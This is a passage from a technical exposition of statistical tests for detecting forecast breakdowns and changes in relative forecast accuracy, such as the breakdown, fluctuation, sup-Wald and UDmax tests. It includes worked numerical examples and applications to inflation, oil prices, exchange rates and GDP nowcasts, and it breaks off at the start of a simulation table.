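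Rossi reports a 2015 argument by Francis Diebold for using forecast tests more cautiously. Diebold argues that they are the right tool for evaluating forecasts, but that a researcher interested in a particular feature of a model, such as whether its parameters are stable, may do better with an in-sample test, because splitting the data and working through forecast errors can waste power. This is compatible with the position above, since the two concern different questions. The earlier figures of 0.6 and 0.28 give a rough idea of how much power can be lost.

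### What the test detects in simulations

To measure power, Giacomini and Rossi simulated 5,000 records with a change of each size. They compared the breakdown test with Elliott and Müller's test for parameter changes and with a test of whether the forecast errors average zero. The simulated forecaster always predicted the average of the observations in the estimation window.

The breakdown test did worse than both rivals when the mean shifted permanently halfway through 300 observations. Its power improved when the evaluation used an asymmetric loss function, as the theory predicts. Under the rolling scheme, it did best when the mean switched back and forth every 50 observations in a record of 600. It was the only test with any power when the variance of the noise rose and the mean stayed constant, because more noise changes neither the parameters nor the average error. A fall in the variance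 didn't trigger it, as expected of a one-sided test.

In another design, the mean changed after 100 of 400 observations, and after observation 200 the outcome began to depend on a new, serially correlated variable. Tests for parameter breaks are no longer ideal for detecting such a change, and the breakdown test's performance was much closer to that of the competing tests.

The contrast between permanent and recurring shifts comes from how the estimation window moves. Under the fixed scheme, a permanent shift of size *d* in the mean adds $d^2$ to every later loss. Under the rolling scheme, as in the ten-number example, the forecasts adapt while the in-sample fit worsens. Once more than half the window comes from after the shift, the surprise losses are negative on average. Leaving overfitting aside, the surprise losses average only $d^2/6$ over the first *m* forecasts after the shift, and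 zero after that.

A single shift therefore gives the rolling test little to detect. If the mean keeps switching, each switch produces new surprise losses. In the 600-observation design, where the first fit uses 50 observations, the average surprise loss under the rolling scheme is about a third as large as under the fixed one. But $\hat\sigma$ is only about one-fourteenth as large, so the rolling test has much more power.

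Some of the rolling test's advantage is probably spurious, because the draft's power figures use the notation of the uncorrected test. With a window of 50 and 550 forecasts, overfitting alone would centre the uncorrected rolling statistic near 2.7, and the test would reject about 85% of the time even with no change. A corrected version should still do well, since a mean that switches between −0.3 and 0.3 would add more than 3 to the statistic. But we can't tell from the published curves how much of the advantage is real.

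The simulations also favor the test by ending the first estimation window exactly where the first change occurs. Giacomini and Rossi describe this timing as the worst case for a forecaster, but Perron and Yamamoto (2018) argue in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* that it is the best case for the test. An analyst with real data doesn't know the date of the change, and a window that ends before or after that date mixes good and bad forecasts on one side of the comparison.

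### Why a rejection need not mean a new model

The test can reject because the noise variance has risen. The forecaster's losses then grow, but under a symmetric loss such as squared error, the best point forecast is still the expected outcome, whatever the variance. Replacing the model would gain nothing and might discard a good one. The test cannot distinguish this case from a change in the coefficients, so Giacomini and Rossi say that a rejection does not by itself suggest a course of action when the forecast is a single number and the loss is symmetric.

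An increase in noise, whatever its cause, matters to anyone who relies on the stated precision of a forecast. A central bank that publishes a range around its inflation forecast has to widen the range when the noise increases. It also matters when the loss is asymmetric. A power company that loses far more from underestimating demand than from overestimating it will want to forecast above the expected value, and by a larger margin when demand is less certain.

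Casini adds an intermediate response, which is to keep the model but change how much past data it uses. If the noise has grown but the relationship is the same, a longer estimation window may give better forecasts. After a change in the coefficients, a forecaster would instead shorten the window, because old data is misleading. It therefore makes sense to find out which kind of change has occurred after a rejection. Checking the signed errors helps, since extra noise produces larger misses in both directions, while a shift in the level of the series makes most misses fall on the same side.

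### Inflation forecasts from the Phillips curve

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which central banks had long used as a guide to policy. Their version predicts the change in inflation from past unemployment and past changes in inflation. They cite a 2002 study by Fisher, Liu and Zhou, which had already found that the curve forecast inflation well one year ahead between 1977 and 1984 but not between 1993 and 2000.

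Economic statistics go through revisions for years after they first appear, so a fair test of a forecaster should use the figures available at the time. Giacomini and Rossi did this with quarterly observations, a rolling window of 60 quarters, and forecasts starting in 1993. Because this left them with a small sample, they repeated the exercise with revised monthly data from 1959 to mid-2004 and a rolling window of 241 months, so that the forecasts start in 1979. They tried five choices of lag lengths in each case and obtained these *p*-values, where a value below 0.05 is evidence of a breakdown at the 5% level:

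| Forecast horizon | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Not available | 0.004 to 0.039 |
| 3 months | 0.000 for one choice, 0.450 to 0.874 for the others | 0.256 to 0.524 |
| 12 months | 0.000 to 0.002 | 0.111 to 0.948 |

The model breaks down at the one-year horizon with real-time data, but with revised data it breaks down at one month and seems fine at one year. The two exercises also differ in period, frequency and window length, so the comparison can't show that data revisions hide breakdowns that forecasters experienced at the time.

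The evidence for both results is weaker than the *p*-values make it look. The draft reports 95 real-time forecasts, but that is about the number of quarters in the whole sample, and there would be only about 35 forecasts from 1993 to 2001. Because one-year forecasts made every quarter overlap, these cover roughly nine separate years. The table also uses the test without the correction for overfitting. For the revised data and the model with the most lags, which has seven parameters, overfitting would add about 1.0 to the statistic if the errors were normal. Subtracting that would raise the one-month *p*-value from 0.039 to about 0.2. For the smallest model, it would rise from 0.004 to about 0.01, so there is still evidence of a one-month breakdown, but it depends on the choice of lags.

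### Predicting the next breakdown

A positive average surprise loss in the past is a reason to expect more of the same. Giacomini and Rossi go further and look for variables that predict when the surprise losses will be large. They regress them on information available when the forecast was made:

$$SL_{t+\tau} = \delta_0 + z_t'\delta_1 + \text{error}$$

The predictors $z_t$ might include earlier surprise losses, leading indicators of the business cycle, interest rates or stock market volatility. A joint test of whether all the coefficients, including the intercept, are zero can detect breakdowns that come and go with $z_t$ even if they average out over the whole record. The fitted values are forecasts of the surprise loss, so a forecaster can compute a one-sided 95% confidence band around them and expect a breakdown whenever the lower limit is above zero. The standard error of the intercept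 needs the same correction for the estimation scheme as the breakdown test, but the other standard errors don't as long as the predictors carry no information about the variance of the losses or their correlation over time.

For the Phillips curve, Giacomini and Rossi used the revised data. Their predictors were the volatility of inflation over the previous 241 months and the behaviour of the Federal Reserve. They summarised the Fed's behaviour by estimating, over the same rolling window, how strongly and how gradually it adjusted interest rates in response to inflation and the output gap (how far the economy is from full capacity).

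Volatility predicted the surprise losses at three and twelve months, with *p*-values of 0.010 or lower, and somewhat less clearly at one month. Among the policy measures, gradualness mattered at twelve months and the response to the output gap at one month, while the response to inflation did not matter at any horizon. Giacomini and Rossi describe the evidence that the three policy measures matter jointly as strong at one and twelve months, but the *p*-values range from 0.023 to 0.099, and only three of the ten are below 0.05.

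Higher volatility went with smaller surprise losses at every horizon. At least part of this effect comes from how volatility is measured, which is as the variance of the variable being forecast over a window as long as the estimation window. After a turbulent period, the in-sample losses are high, so the next loss is less likely to exceed them. If the window covers only calm years, the in-sample losses are low, and an ordinary amount of turbulence will produce a surprise loss. The finding is a useful warning about calm estimation windows, but it is weak evidence that volatile inflation makes the Phillips curve more reliable.

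These predictors also have little independent variation. The forecasts cover about 25 years and each value of $z_t$ summarises the 20 years before it, so successive values are nearly identical. Two slow-moving series often appear related by chance, so the stated *p*-values are probably too small. A link with monetary policy is plausible on other grounds. Rossi mentions the argument that a central bank which successfully offsets predictable movements in inflation will leave nothing for a simple forecasting model to predict.

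At the one-year horizon, the fitted surprise losses point to a breakdown while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. The ordinary breakdown test detected no breakdown at this horizon in the same revised data. The calmer later years seem to have offset the bad years under Volcker in the test's average, which is the problem Casini raised. The real-time results are harder to reconcile with this account, because those forecasts began in 1993, under Greenspan, and showed a clear breakdown at one year.

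In the abstract of the published article, Giacomini and Rossi still report a breakdown in Phillips curve forecasts and link it to inflation volatility and changes in Federal Reserve policy. Judging by the draft, the breakdown is fairly credible for some horizons and periods, but the explanation for it is much more tentative.

### A test for short episodes

Casini's test addresses the averaging problem. It is designed to detect sustained improvements as well as deteriorations, including episodes that are short compared with the stable period before them.

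The test divides the out-of-sample period into short blocks, averages the surprise losses within each, and uses the largest deviation between block averages as its statistic. A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose there are 200 in-sample observations and 200 forecasts, the losses are independent with a variance of 2, and the expected loss is higher by 1 for 20 forecasts in a row. The excess averages 0.1 over all 200 forecasts, which is only 0.7 standard errors, but over the 20 bad forecasts it is 3.0 standard errors. Picking the worst of ten blocks makes a large value more likely by chance, so the 5% threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.6, but the episode still exceeds it.

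The threshold for the real test comes from extreme value theory, which describes how large the maximum of many random quantities is likely to be. Unusually, Casini's derivation keeps the time span fixed and lets the observations become more frequent, instead of letting the record grow longer. If nothing has changed, the losses then follow a path without jumps, so a jump followed by a spell at a different level is evidence of instability. Casini argues that this approach also works for monthly or quarterly data and avoids assuming that distant observations are nearly independent.

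In Casini's simulations, the test kept its false alarm rate close to the intended level and had substantially more power than existing tests, especially for short episodes and those late in the record. Late episodes matter most in practice because people who still depend on a forecaster mainly want to know about recent performance. Overlapping blocks did better than separate ones in finite samples.

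### Power that falls as the change grows

One would expect any reasonable test to reject more often when the change is larger. Perron and Yamamoto found that the breakdown test sometimes does the reverse. In some of their simulations its power first rises with the size of the change and then falls back to zero. They identify three mechanisms:

- A shift in the average loss looks like strong serial correlation to a HAC estimator. The larger the shift, the larger the estimated long-run variance, and the statistic shrinks.
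- A change inside the estimation window raises the in-sample losses as well, which leaves less of a difference to detect.
- Many forecasting models use the last value of the series as a predictor. When the level of the series shifts within the estimation window, the coefficient on this value is biased towards one, and the model comes close to forecasting no change. A later shift in level then causes one very large miss, after which the losses return to normal.

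The last of these had the most severe effects, though it is debatable whether it is a failure of the test. A model that makes one bad forecast after each shift and then recovers has higher losses than necessary, but they are no worse after the shift than before. That might satisfy a user of the forecasts, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to understand the series.

Perron and Yamamoto recommend the fixed scheme for testing even when the forecaster refits the model in practice. Refitting helps forecasts recover after a change, which makes the change harder to detect. The fixed scheme is therefore good for finding out whether the relationship between the model and the data has changed, but it is less suitable for judging the forecasts actually issued, since it tests forecasts that a refitting forecaster never made.

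They also propose tests that do not require the analyst to guess the date of the change. The double sup-Wald test starts with a short estimation window of *m* observations and computes the losses of all later forecasts. It then tries every possible date $T_b$ for a change in the average of these losses, apart from the first and last 10%, and records the largest value of

$$\frac{SSR - SSR(T_b)}{\hat V}.$$

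Here *SSR* is the sum of squared deviations of the losses from a single average, $SSR(T_b)$ is the same sum with separate averages before and after $T_b$, and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the long-run variance that allows for the change. The analyst repeats the calculation for a range of values of *m* and keeps the largest result, so the test has its own critical values.

The core of this procedure compares out-of-sample losses only with each other, so an analyst can also apply it to the single record of a survey forecaster or anyone else without a known in-sample fit. It rejects when forecasts improve as well as when they deteriorate, so the analyst has to check the direction of the change.

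A second proposal, the total loss UDmax test, uses in-sample as well as out-of-sample losses and allows for up to five changes. In simulations with 150 observations and single or repeated changes in the mean or the variance, only this test and the double sup-Wald test kept gaining power in every design as the changes grew, and they did so only under the fixed scheme. The total loss test was usually more powerful for small changes, and Perron and Yamamoto recommend it as the first choice. The double sup-Wald test's false alarm rate was close to the nominal rate unless the range of values for *m* was very wide.

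An example using monthly crude oil prices from 1986 to 2011 illustrates the difference. It uses two deliberately simple models, one that forecasts a constant and one that also uses the last price. The price level changed enormously after 2000, so a good test should reject. With a fixed window, the new tests rejected at the 1% level for both models. The original breakdown test almost never did, whether the estimation window ended in July 1990, just before the Gulf War, or in July 2007, before the financial crisis. The example demonstrates the original test's low power well, but it is weaker evidence of the new tests' accuracy, because oil prices wander so persistently that they strain the assumptions behind all of these tests.

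### Losses with long memory

*Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (Kreye and Sibbertsen, 2024) deals with this kind of persistence. In a series with long memory, the correlation between observations fades so slowly as they get further apart that the sum in the formula for the long-run variance grows without limit. Such a series can spend long periods above or below its average with no change in the process that generates it, and a test that assumes short memory will wrongly flag these periods as breaks.

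Kreye and Sibbertsen show that squared forecast errors can inherit long memory from the series being forecast, and that the amount depends on the forecast's bias. Long memory is measured on a scale where 0 means none and stationary series stay below 0.5. If the series is at 0.4, the squared errors of a biased forecast can also be at 0.4, while those of an unbiased forecast would be at 0.3. If the series is at 0.25 or below, the squared errors of an unbiased forecast have no long memory. Standard tests are therefore least reliable for forecasters who are persistently too high or too low.

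Their test keeps the structure of the double sup-Wald test but replaces the HAC estimator with one that allows for long memory, and uses a matching method to locate the change. They compared it with the original version on simulated series of 500 observations, with a shift in level from the 300th onwards. The original version raised too many false alarms in every setting, and on average it raised more as the memory got stronger. The new test rejected slightly too rarely on average. It still had more power at every level of memory, even though rejecting too often gave the original an advantage. At the strongest level of memory, the original lost power as the shift grew.

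Kreye and Sibbertsen then applied the test to electricity prices and found that forecasts for Europe broke down with the energy crisis that began in 2021, while the results for the United States were mixed. Their test is designed to detect a single change, because no method yet existed for locating several changes in a series with long memory. This makes it difficult to apply to prices that jump in a crisis and later fall back.

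## Testing a forecaster against a benchmark over time

An energy crisis raises every forecaster's losses, so rival forecasts of electricity prices can all fail a breakdown test at once. Choosing between them requires comparing their losses on the same items. One way is to subtract the forecaster's loss from the benchmark's, which gives a positive difference when the forecaster beats the benchmark. If a shock hits both, much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. The calculation also doesn't require an in-sample loss.

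### The average loss difference

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. For a record of *P* loss differences with average $\bar d$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{P}\;\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the long-run variance of the loss differences. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic is roughly standard normal in a long record, so the two-sided 5% thresholds are again ±1.96.

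Suppose a record covers 300 monthly forecasts. The loss differences average +0.20 over the first 150 months and −0.20 over the last 150, and their standard deviation over the whole record is 0.6. The variance of 0.36 consists of 0.32 from noise within each half and 0.04 from the gap between the halves. If the noise has no serial correlation, the statistic is 4.3 for the first half, −4.3 for the second, and zero for the whole record.

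The test's result is correct, because the two forecasters are equally accurate on average. But someone choosing a forecaster for next month would want to know that the benchmark has been more accurate for the past twelve and a half years.

### The fluctuation test

The fluctuation test applies the same statistic to one stretch of the record at a time. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, introduced it to make use of the whole path of relative performance, which an average discards. The procedure has four steps:

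1. Choose a window length *m*, smaller than *P*.
2. Estimate $\hat\sigma$ from all *P* loss differences.
3. For every run of *m* consecutive loss differences, compute

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j.$$

4. Take the largest absolute value of $F_t$ and reject if it is above the critical value for the ratio $m/P$.

With *P* = 300 and *m* = 90, there are 211 overlapping windows. A plot of $F_t$ against time shows in which windows $F_t$ crossed the critical value, and the sign of $F_t$ shows whether the forecaster or the benchmark performed better.

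The critical value has to be above 1.96 because the test uses the most extreme of many windows. For ten separate, independent windows it would be 2.80. Overlapping windows offer more chances of an extreme value, so the published figure for windows of a tenth of the record is higher still. Longer windows share most of their observations and give fewer distinct chances, and as *m* approaches *P* only one window remains and the critical value falls towards 1.96. Giacomini and Rossi found the values by simulation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level they are:

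| $m/P$ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value | 3.393 | 3.179 | 3.012 | 2.890 | 2.779 | 2.634 | 2.560 | 2.433 | 2.248 |

In the 300-month example, a window of 90 months that lies wholly within the first half has an average loss difference of about 0.20. If the analyst ignores serial correlation, $F_t$ is $\sqrt{90} \times 0.20/0.6 = 3.16$. This is above 3.012, so the test rejects, and the path of $F_t$ shows the forecaster ahead early on and the benchmark ahead later. (In a real record the largest value would usually be somewhat higher, because the most extreme window also benefits from luck.)

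The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero at every date. This is also false if the forecaster has always been better than the benchmark by the same amount, so a rejection alone does not show that anything changed.

Unlike the breakdown test, the fluctuation test evaluates the forecasts as issued, including any error from estimating the model, so $\hat\sigma$ needs no extra terms for that error. Rossi notes that this version of the test works for forecasts from almost any source, including surveys, as long as the loss differences don't behave like a random walk. For model forecasts, the theory assumes a rolling window of fixed length.

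Rossi used the test to look for what the economist Allan Timmermann called pockets of predictability in US stock returns. She compared six predictors, such as the gap between the yields of risky and safe corporate bonds, with a random walk. All but the long-term bond yield beat the random walk at some time, but only sporadically. The bond-yield gap did best in the 1950s. None of the six beat a forecast equal to the historical average. Testing six predictors at the 5% level gives up to a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so a single pocket would be weak evidence.

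### The one-time reversal test

Giacomini and Rossi's second test is for cases where the lead changes hands abruptly. Let $S_t$ be the sum of the first *t* loss differences. For every candidate date *t*, the analyst computes

$$\Phi(t) = \frac{S_P^2}{\hat\sigma^2 P} + \frac{\left(S_t - \frac{t}{P}S_P\right)^2}{\hat\sigma^2 P\,\frac{t}{P}\left(1-\frac{t}{P}\right)}$$

and takes the largest value. The first term is the square of the Diebold–Mariano statistic and grows when one forecaster is better overall. The second grows when the average loss difference before *t* differs from the average after it. The date with the largest value is the estimated date of the reversal.

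The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record because a candidate date very near either end leaves too few observations on one side to estimate an average. Donald Andrews recommended 15% in 1993 for researchers with no better information, according to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that searches for a break at an unknown date.

In the example, the first term is zero because the two halves cancel. At *t* = 150 the sum of the loss differences is 30, and the second term is $900/(0.36 \times 300 \times 0.25) = 33.3$. The 5% critical value is about 10, so the rejection is much clearer than with the fluctuation test. This record is well suited to a test that searches for a single split. Rossi recommends the fluctuation test for small, continuous changes and the one-time reversal test for large, sudden ones.

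### A shift that looks like serial correlation

Both calculations treated the loss differences as serially uncorrelated. An analyst with real data can't assume that and would normally use a HAC estimator. The Newey–West version, also called the Bartlett version, with bandwidth *q* is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{q}\right)\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sample covariance between loss differences *j* months apart, measured from the average of the whole record.

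In the example, that average is zero. Loss differences tend to be above it in the first half and below it in the second, so neighbouring months are usually on the same side. This makes every covariance at a short lag about 0.04, even though the noise is independent from month to month. With a bandwidth of 5, the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 2. The covariance terms add $2 \times 2 \times 0.04 = 0.16$ to the variance, raising $\hat\sigma$ from 0.60 to 0.72. The fluctuation statistic falls from 3.16 to about 2.63, below 3.012, so the test no longer rejects. The shift has raised both the numerator and the denominator, as in Perron and Yamamoto's study of the breakdown test.

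A larger shift doesn't necessarily help. If the average loss difference is $+s$ in one half and $-s$ in the other, and the noise has variance *v*, the estimated variance is approximately $v + qs^2$. For a window within one half, the statistic is then

$$F = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,s}{\sqrt{v + q s^2}},$$

which can never exceed $\sqrt{m/q}$, however large *s* becomes. For *m* = 90 and a bandwidth of 10 the limit is 3.0, just below the critical value. Luck aside, no reversal of any size would then lead to a rejection.

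The choice of window also matters a great deal. For the same 300 months, the statistics are:

| $m/P$ | *m* | Ignoring serial correlation | Bartlett, bandwidth 5 | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 3.393 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 3.16 | 2.63 | 3.012 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 4.08 | 3.40 | 2.779 |
| 0.7 | 210 | 2.07 | 1.72 | 2.560 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 2.248 |

Short windows contain too few observations, while windows longer than 150 months include parts of both halves, which partly cancel. The test rejects even with the HAC estimator when the window is exactly half the record, but only because that length happens to match the two regimes. As with the split in the breakdown test, the analyst should choose the window before looking at the losses.

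The one-time reversal statistic falls from 33.3 to 23.1 with the HAC estimator, but the test still rejects easily, so in this example the loss of power is a serious problem only for the other test.

### Martins and Perron's simulations

Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, argue that this problem undermines both tests in practice. Giacomini and Rossi's formulas include a HAC estimator, but in their simulations and exchange rate application they assumed that loss differences are uncorrelated and used the ordinary sample variance. According to Martins and Perron, the good power that Giacomini and Rossi reported is an artefact of this assumption.

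To show that the assumption is risky, Martins and Perron simulated equally accurate forecasters whose loss differences had a serial correlation of 0.75. With the bandwidth fixed at 2, all the tests rejected equal accuracy nearly 70% of the time at a nominal size of 5%. At that correlation, the long-run variance is seven times the ordinary variance, but a Bartlett estimator with a bandwidth of 2 gives only 1.75 times the ordinary variance. The fluctuation statistic is divided by the square root of this estimate, so it is about twice as large as it should be. Choosing the bandwidth from the data with Andrews's method reduced the size of Giacomini and Rossi's tests to between 5 and 10%.

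Software can make it easy to ignore serial correlation by mistake. Fabian Krueger's function for running the fluctuation test in the statistical language R does so by default, because it uses no lags unless the user sets them. The example in its documentation uses four lags.

Martins and Perron then measured power with Giacomini and Rossi's own design. The outcome depends on a predictor *X*:

$$Y_t = \left(\mp\beta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}\right)X_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

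where the sign in front of $\beta$ is negative before the break and positive after it. The forecaster estimates the coefficient over a rolling window of *R* observations, and the benchmark always forecasts zero. The small term $1/\sqrt{R}$ is there so that, when $\beta$ is zero, the benefit of using the predictor roughly offsets the cost of estimating its coefficient. Larger values of $\beta$ mean a larger break, which comes either one third or two thirds of the way through the out-of-sample period. With the data-based bandwidth and 5% tests, the results were:

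| Break | $m/P$ | Fluctuation test | One-time reversal test | UDmax test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one third | 0.3 | Peaks near 0.90 | Reaches about 0.60 | Approaches 1 |
| After one third | 0.7 | Peaks near 0.37 | Reaches about 0.55 | Approaches 1 |
| After two thirds | 0.3 | Peaks near 0.85, then falls to about 0.70 | Peaks just below 1 | Approaches 1 |
| After two thirds | 0.7 | Peaks near 0.15 | Peaks just below 1 | Approaches 1 |

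The UDmax test is one of Martins and Perron's alternatives, described below. The fluctuation test did worst with long windows, where its chance of detecting a very large break in the record could be less than one in six.

The early break is harder partly because the forecaster has time to adapt to it. The predictor is equally useful whether its coefficient is positive or negative, so the forecaster beats the benchmark before the break. Just after the break, the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign, so the forecasts are much worse than a forecast of zero. Once more than half of the estimation window comes from after the break, the forecaster is ahead again. One break in the data therefore causes two changes in relative accuracy if enough of the record remains for the forecaster to recover. That probably explains why tests designed for a single change did worse with the early break.

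Martins and Perron argue that the data-based method does not pick too large a bandwidth for the fluctuation test when there is a break. The average bandwidth was only 4 to 6 for values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, about the same as the default in common software. When they repeated the simulations with a fixed bandwidth of 5, the test's power kept rising with the size of the break in some of the cases where it had previously fallen, but their alternatives still had more power overall, sometimes by a wide margin. The fall in power is milder with a bandwidth of 3 and much worse with 9.

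The criticism seems right about the calculation an analyst should do, but it is less conclusive about how much power the fluctuation test loses in a given application, because that depends on the break, the window and the bandwidth together. The 300-month example shows how much the window alone can matter. Changing volatility in the loss differences is another complication, besides serial correlation. According to *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, it can distort false alarm rates and reduce power. The paper proposes bootstrap versions of these tests, which find critical values by resimulating the data.

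### Testing whether relative accuracy changed

Martins and Perron instead apply ordinary tests for a change in the mean to the loss differences. The sup-Wald test searches for a single change in the same way as Perron and Yamamoto's double sup-Wald test, but on loss differences, and it skips the first and last 15% of dates. The UDmax test repeats the search for two, three, four and five changes, divides each result by the number of changes, and takes the largest.

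The important difference from the fluctuation test is that this test measures variance around separate averages before and after the candidate date, so a shift at that date does not contribute to it. In the 300-month example, allowing for the change at month 150 lowers the sum of squared deviations by 12 and leaves a variance of 0.32 with no spurious correlation. The statistic is $12/0.32 = 37.5$, above the critical value of about 9. Doubling the shift would quadruple the numerator without changing the denominator.

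The sup-Wald test can still lose power if there are two changes and it can remove only one. In the simulations with an early break, its power levelled off or fell as $\beta$ grew, while the UDmax test's power kept rising. With the late break, the sup-Wald test did best and the UDmax test was a close second. Martins and Perron recommend UDmax.

These tests differ from Giacomini and Rossi's in their null hypothesis, which is that the expected loss difference is some constant *c*, not necessarily zero. A forecaster who has beaten the benchmark by 0.20 in every period satisfies this hypothesis, so the tests will not detect the advantage however long the record is. They are therefore suited to checking whether a lead has changed, but they can't establish that there is a lead.

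Martins and Perron suggest using two tests in sequence. The analyst first runs sup-Wald or UDmax, and a rejection means that relative accuracy has changed. If the test doesn't reject, the analyst tests the average loss difference to find out whether one forecaster has been better throughout. Martins and Perron put the false alarm rate of this sequence at 0.95 × 5%, or slightly under 5%, but that is only the chance of a false alarm at the second step. The first step has its own 5% rate, so for two equally accurate forecasters the sequence will report some difference nearly 10% of the time. Running each test at the 2.5% level would bring the overall rate down to about 5%.

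### The pound and the dollar

Exchange rates are a classic case in which a forecaster beats the benchmark in some periods but not in others. Uncovered interest rate parity is the theory that the difference between two countries' interest rates predicts how their exchange rate will move. The usual benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts no change and is notoriously hard to beat.

Rossi compares random-walk and interest-parity forecasts of the pound–dollar rate, using monthly data starting in 1973. Over the whole record, the random walk had a slightly smaller average error (0.0245 against 0.0249), but the difference is not significant on a standard test. The fluctuation test shows that interest parity did better in the mid-1980s but has had no significant advantage since then.

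How much this means depends on an adjustment to the loss differences. The random walk is a special case of the interest parity regression with all coefficients set to zero. Even if interest rates truly help to predict exchange rates, the error from estimating the coefficients can make the larger model's forecasts worse. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction that adds back the square of the forecast. If *y* is the change in the exchange rate and *f* is the model's forecast, the adjusted loss difference is

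$$y^2 - \left[(y-f)^2 - f^2\right] = 2yf.$$

The adjusted loss difference is positive whenever the forecast has the right sign. A model whose forecasts tend to point in the right direction can beat the random walk on this measure even if its squared errors are larger. Economists use the measure to find out whether a predictor contains any information. Rossi uses the adjusted losses, but someone who has to rely on the forecasts will care more about the unadjusted ones.

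Martins and Perron re-ran Giacomini and Rossi's original analysis of the pound and the German mark with a HAC estimator. (The original application had also divided each window's sum by a variance from that window, instead of using the full-sample variance in the test's definition.) For the mark, the earlier evidence in favour of interest parity disappeared. The results for the pound depended on the adjustment:

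| Test | Unadjusted losses | Adjusted losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | Barely significant, favours the random walk | Barely significant, favours interest parity |
| Sup-Wald and UDmax | Not significant | Significant at the 1% level |

The change most likely occurred in September 1990. The average adjusted loss difference was 0.0002 before then and −0.00004 afterward, so interest parity did better in the earlier period. But when Martins and Perron tested the earlier period separately, the *t*-statistic was only 0.33. They concluded that interest parity was not significantly better than the random walk in any part of the sample.

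These figures are hard to reconcile. An average of 0.0002 with a *t*-statistic of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.0006. The change that was highly significant in the sup-Wald test was only 0.00024, less than half that standard error. The two calculations must have used very different estimates of the variance, and it isn't clear which is better, so the sup-Wald result is shaky evidence of a change in the 1990s. Interest parity may have had some predictive value for the pound in the 1980s, but the evidence for a usable advantage is weak.

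### Testing the average when the lead changes

Sometimes the average over the whole record matters, not the changes along the way. A company that has relied on one forecasting service for ten years may want to know whether the service beat a free alternative overall, even if the lead changed several times. The Diebold–Mariano test suffers from the same inflated variance here, although it seems suited to the question.

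Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that if the expected loss difference between two forecasters varies over time, the usual estimate of the long-run variance grows without limit as the record gets longer. When the forecasters are equal on average, the false alarm rate of a test for equal average accuracy then falls to zero instead of staying at 5%. The test also has trouble detecting small real differences, although it will still find a fixed difference in a sufficiently long record.

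For example, suppose the loss differences in the 300-month record averaged +0.30 in the first half and −0.10 in the second, with the same noise variance of 0.32. The forecaster is ahead by 0.10 on average. A test using only the noise variance would give a statistic of 3.1. With the standard Bartlett estimator, the statistic is about 2.4 at a bandwidth of 5 and about 1.7 at a bandwidth of 20, so the advantage is no longer significant at the larger bandwidth.

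Harvey and colleagues address this problem by measuring each loss difference from the average of its neighbours instead of the average of the whole record. This removes both gradual and sudden changes in the lead before the analyst estimates the variance. They prove that the modified test recovers the false alarm rate and power that the original has in a stable environment. The analyst still has to choose how many neighbours to average. Averaging too few also removes genuine serial correlation and makes the variance estimate too small.

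### Short episodes and extreme losses

A forecaster's lead over a benchmark is harder to detect when it lasts only a few months than when it lasts for years. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, show that an extreme episode can hide a difference in predictive ability that is obvious when the episode is excluded.

Their example uses estimates of US economic growth in the current quarter, before the official figure is available. The forecaster is the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the benchmark always predicts no growth in nominal GDP. The benchmark is a poor one, since it ignores both inflation and long-run growth, so any useful test should reject. Up to the end of 2019 both tests do. When the first three quarters of 2020 enter the record, the survey's relative advantage increases but neither test rejects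 any longer:

| Period | Survey's error | Benchmark's error | Diebold–Mariano | Largest fluctuation statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 7.27 | 5.83 |
| 2000 to third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | 1.92 | 2.49 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, and positive statistics favour the survey. The critical values are 2.032 for the Diebold–Mariano test, which includes a small-sample adjustment, and 3.012 for the fluctuation test with windows covering 30% of the record.

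Simple arithmetic explains the result. If one loss difference has an enormous value *D* and the others are negligible, the average is $D/P$. The standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{P}$, because a single huge observation dominates the variance as well. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{P} \times D/P}{D/\sqrt{P}} = 1,$$

regardless of the size of *D*. In a later version of the paper, Iacone and colleagues prove that the absolute value of the statistic tends to 1 when the shock is very large relative to the square root of the sample size. This happens even if one forecaster is also systematically better in every other period.

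The same argument applies to the fluctuation test. For a window that contains the shock, the statistic is about $\sqrt{P/m}$, which is 1.83 when the window covers 0.3 of the record and 3.16 when it covers 0.1. Both are below the critical values in the earlier table, so shortening the window does not solve the problem. Giacomini and Rossi's simulations also showed that very short windows distort the false alarm rate in small samples.

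In simulations, Iacone and colleagues compared the two tests with a pair of methods for short episodes. Two forecasters predicted 80 outcomes from noisy measurements of the same variable. One forecaster's measurement noise had four times its usual variance, either throughout the record, in the last 20 periods or in the last period only. The tests rejected equal accuracy, or signalled a change, in these percentages of simulated records:

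| Period with extra noise | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
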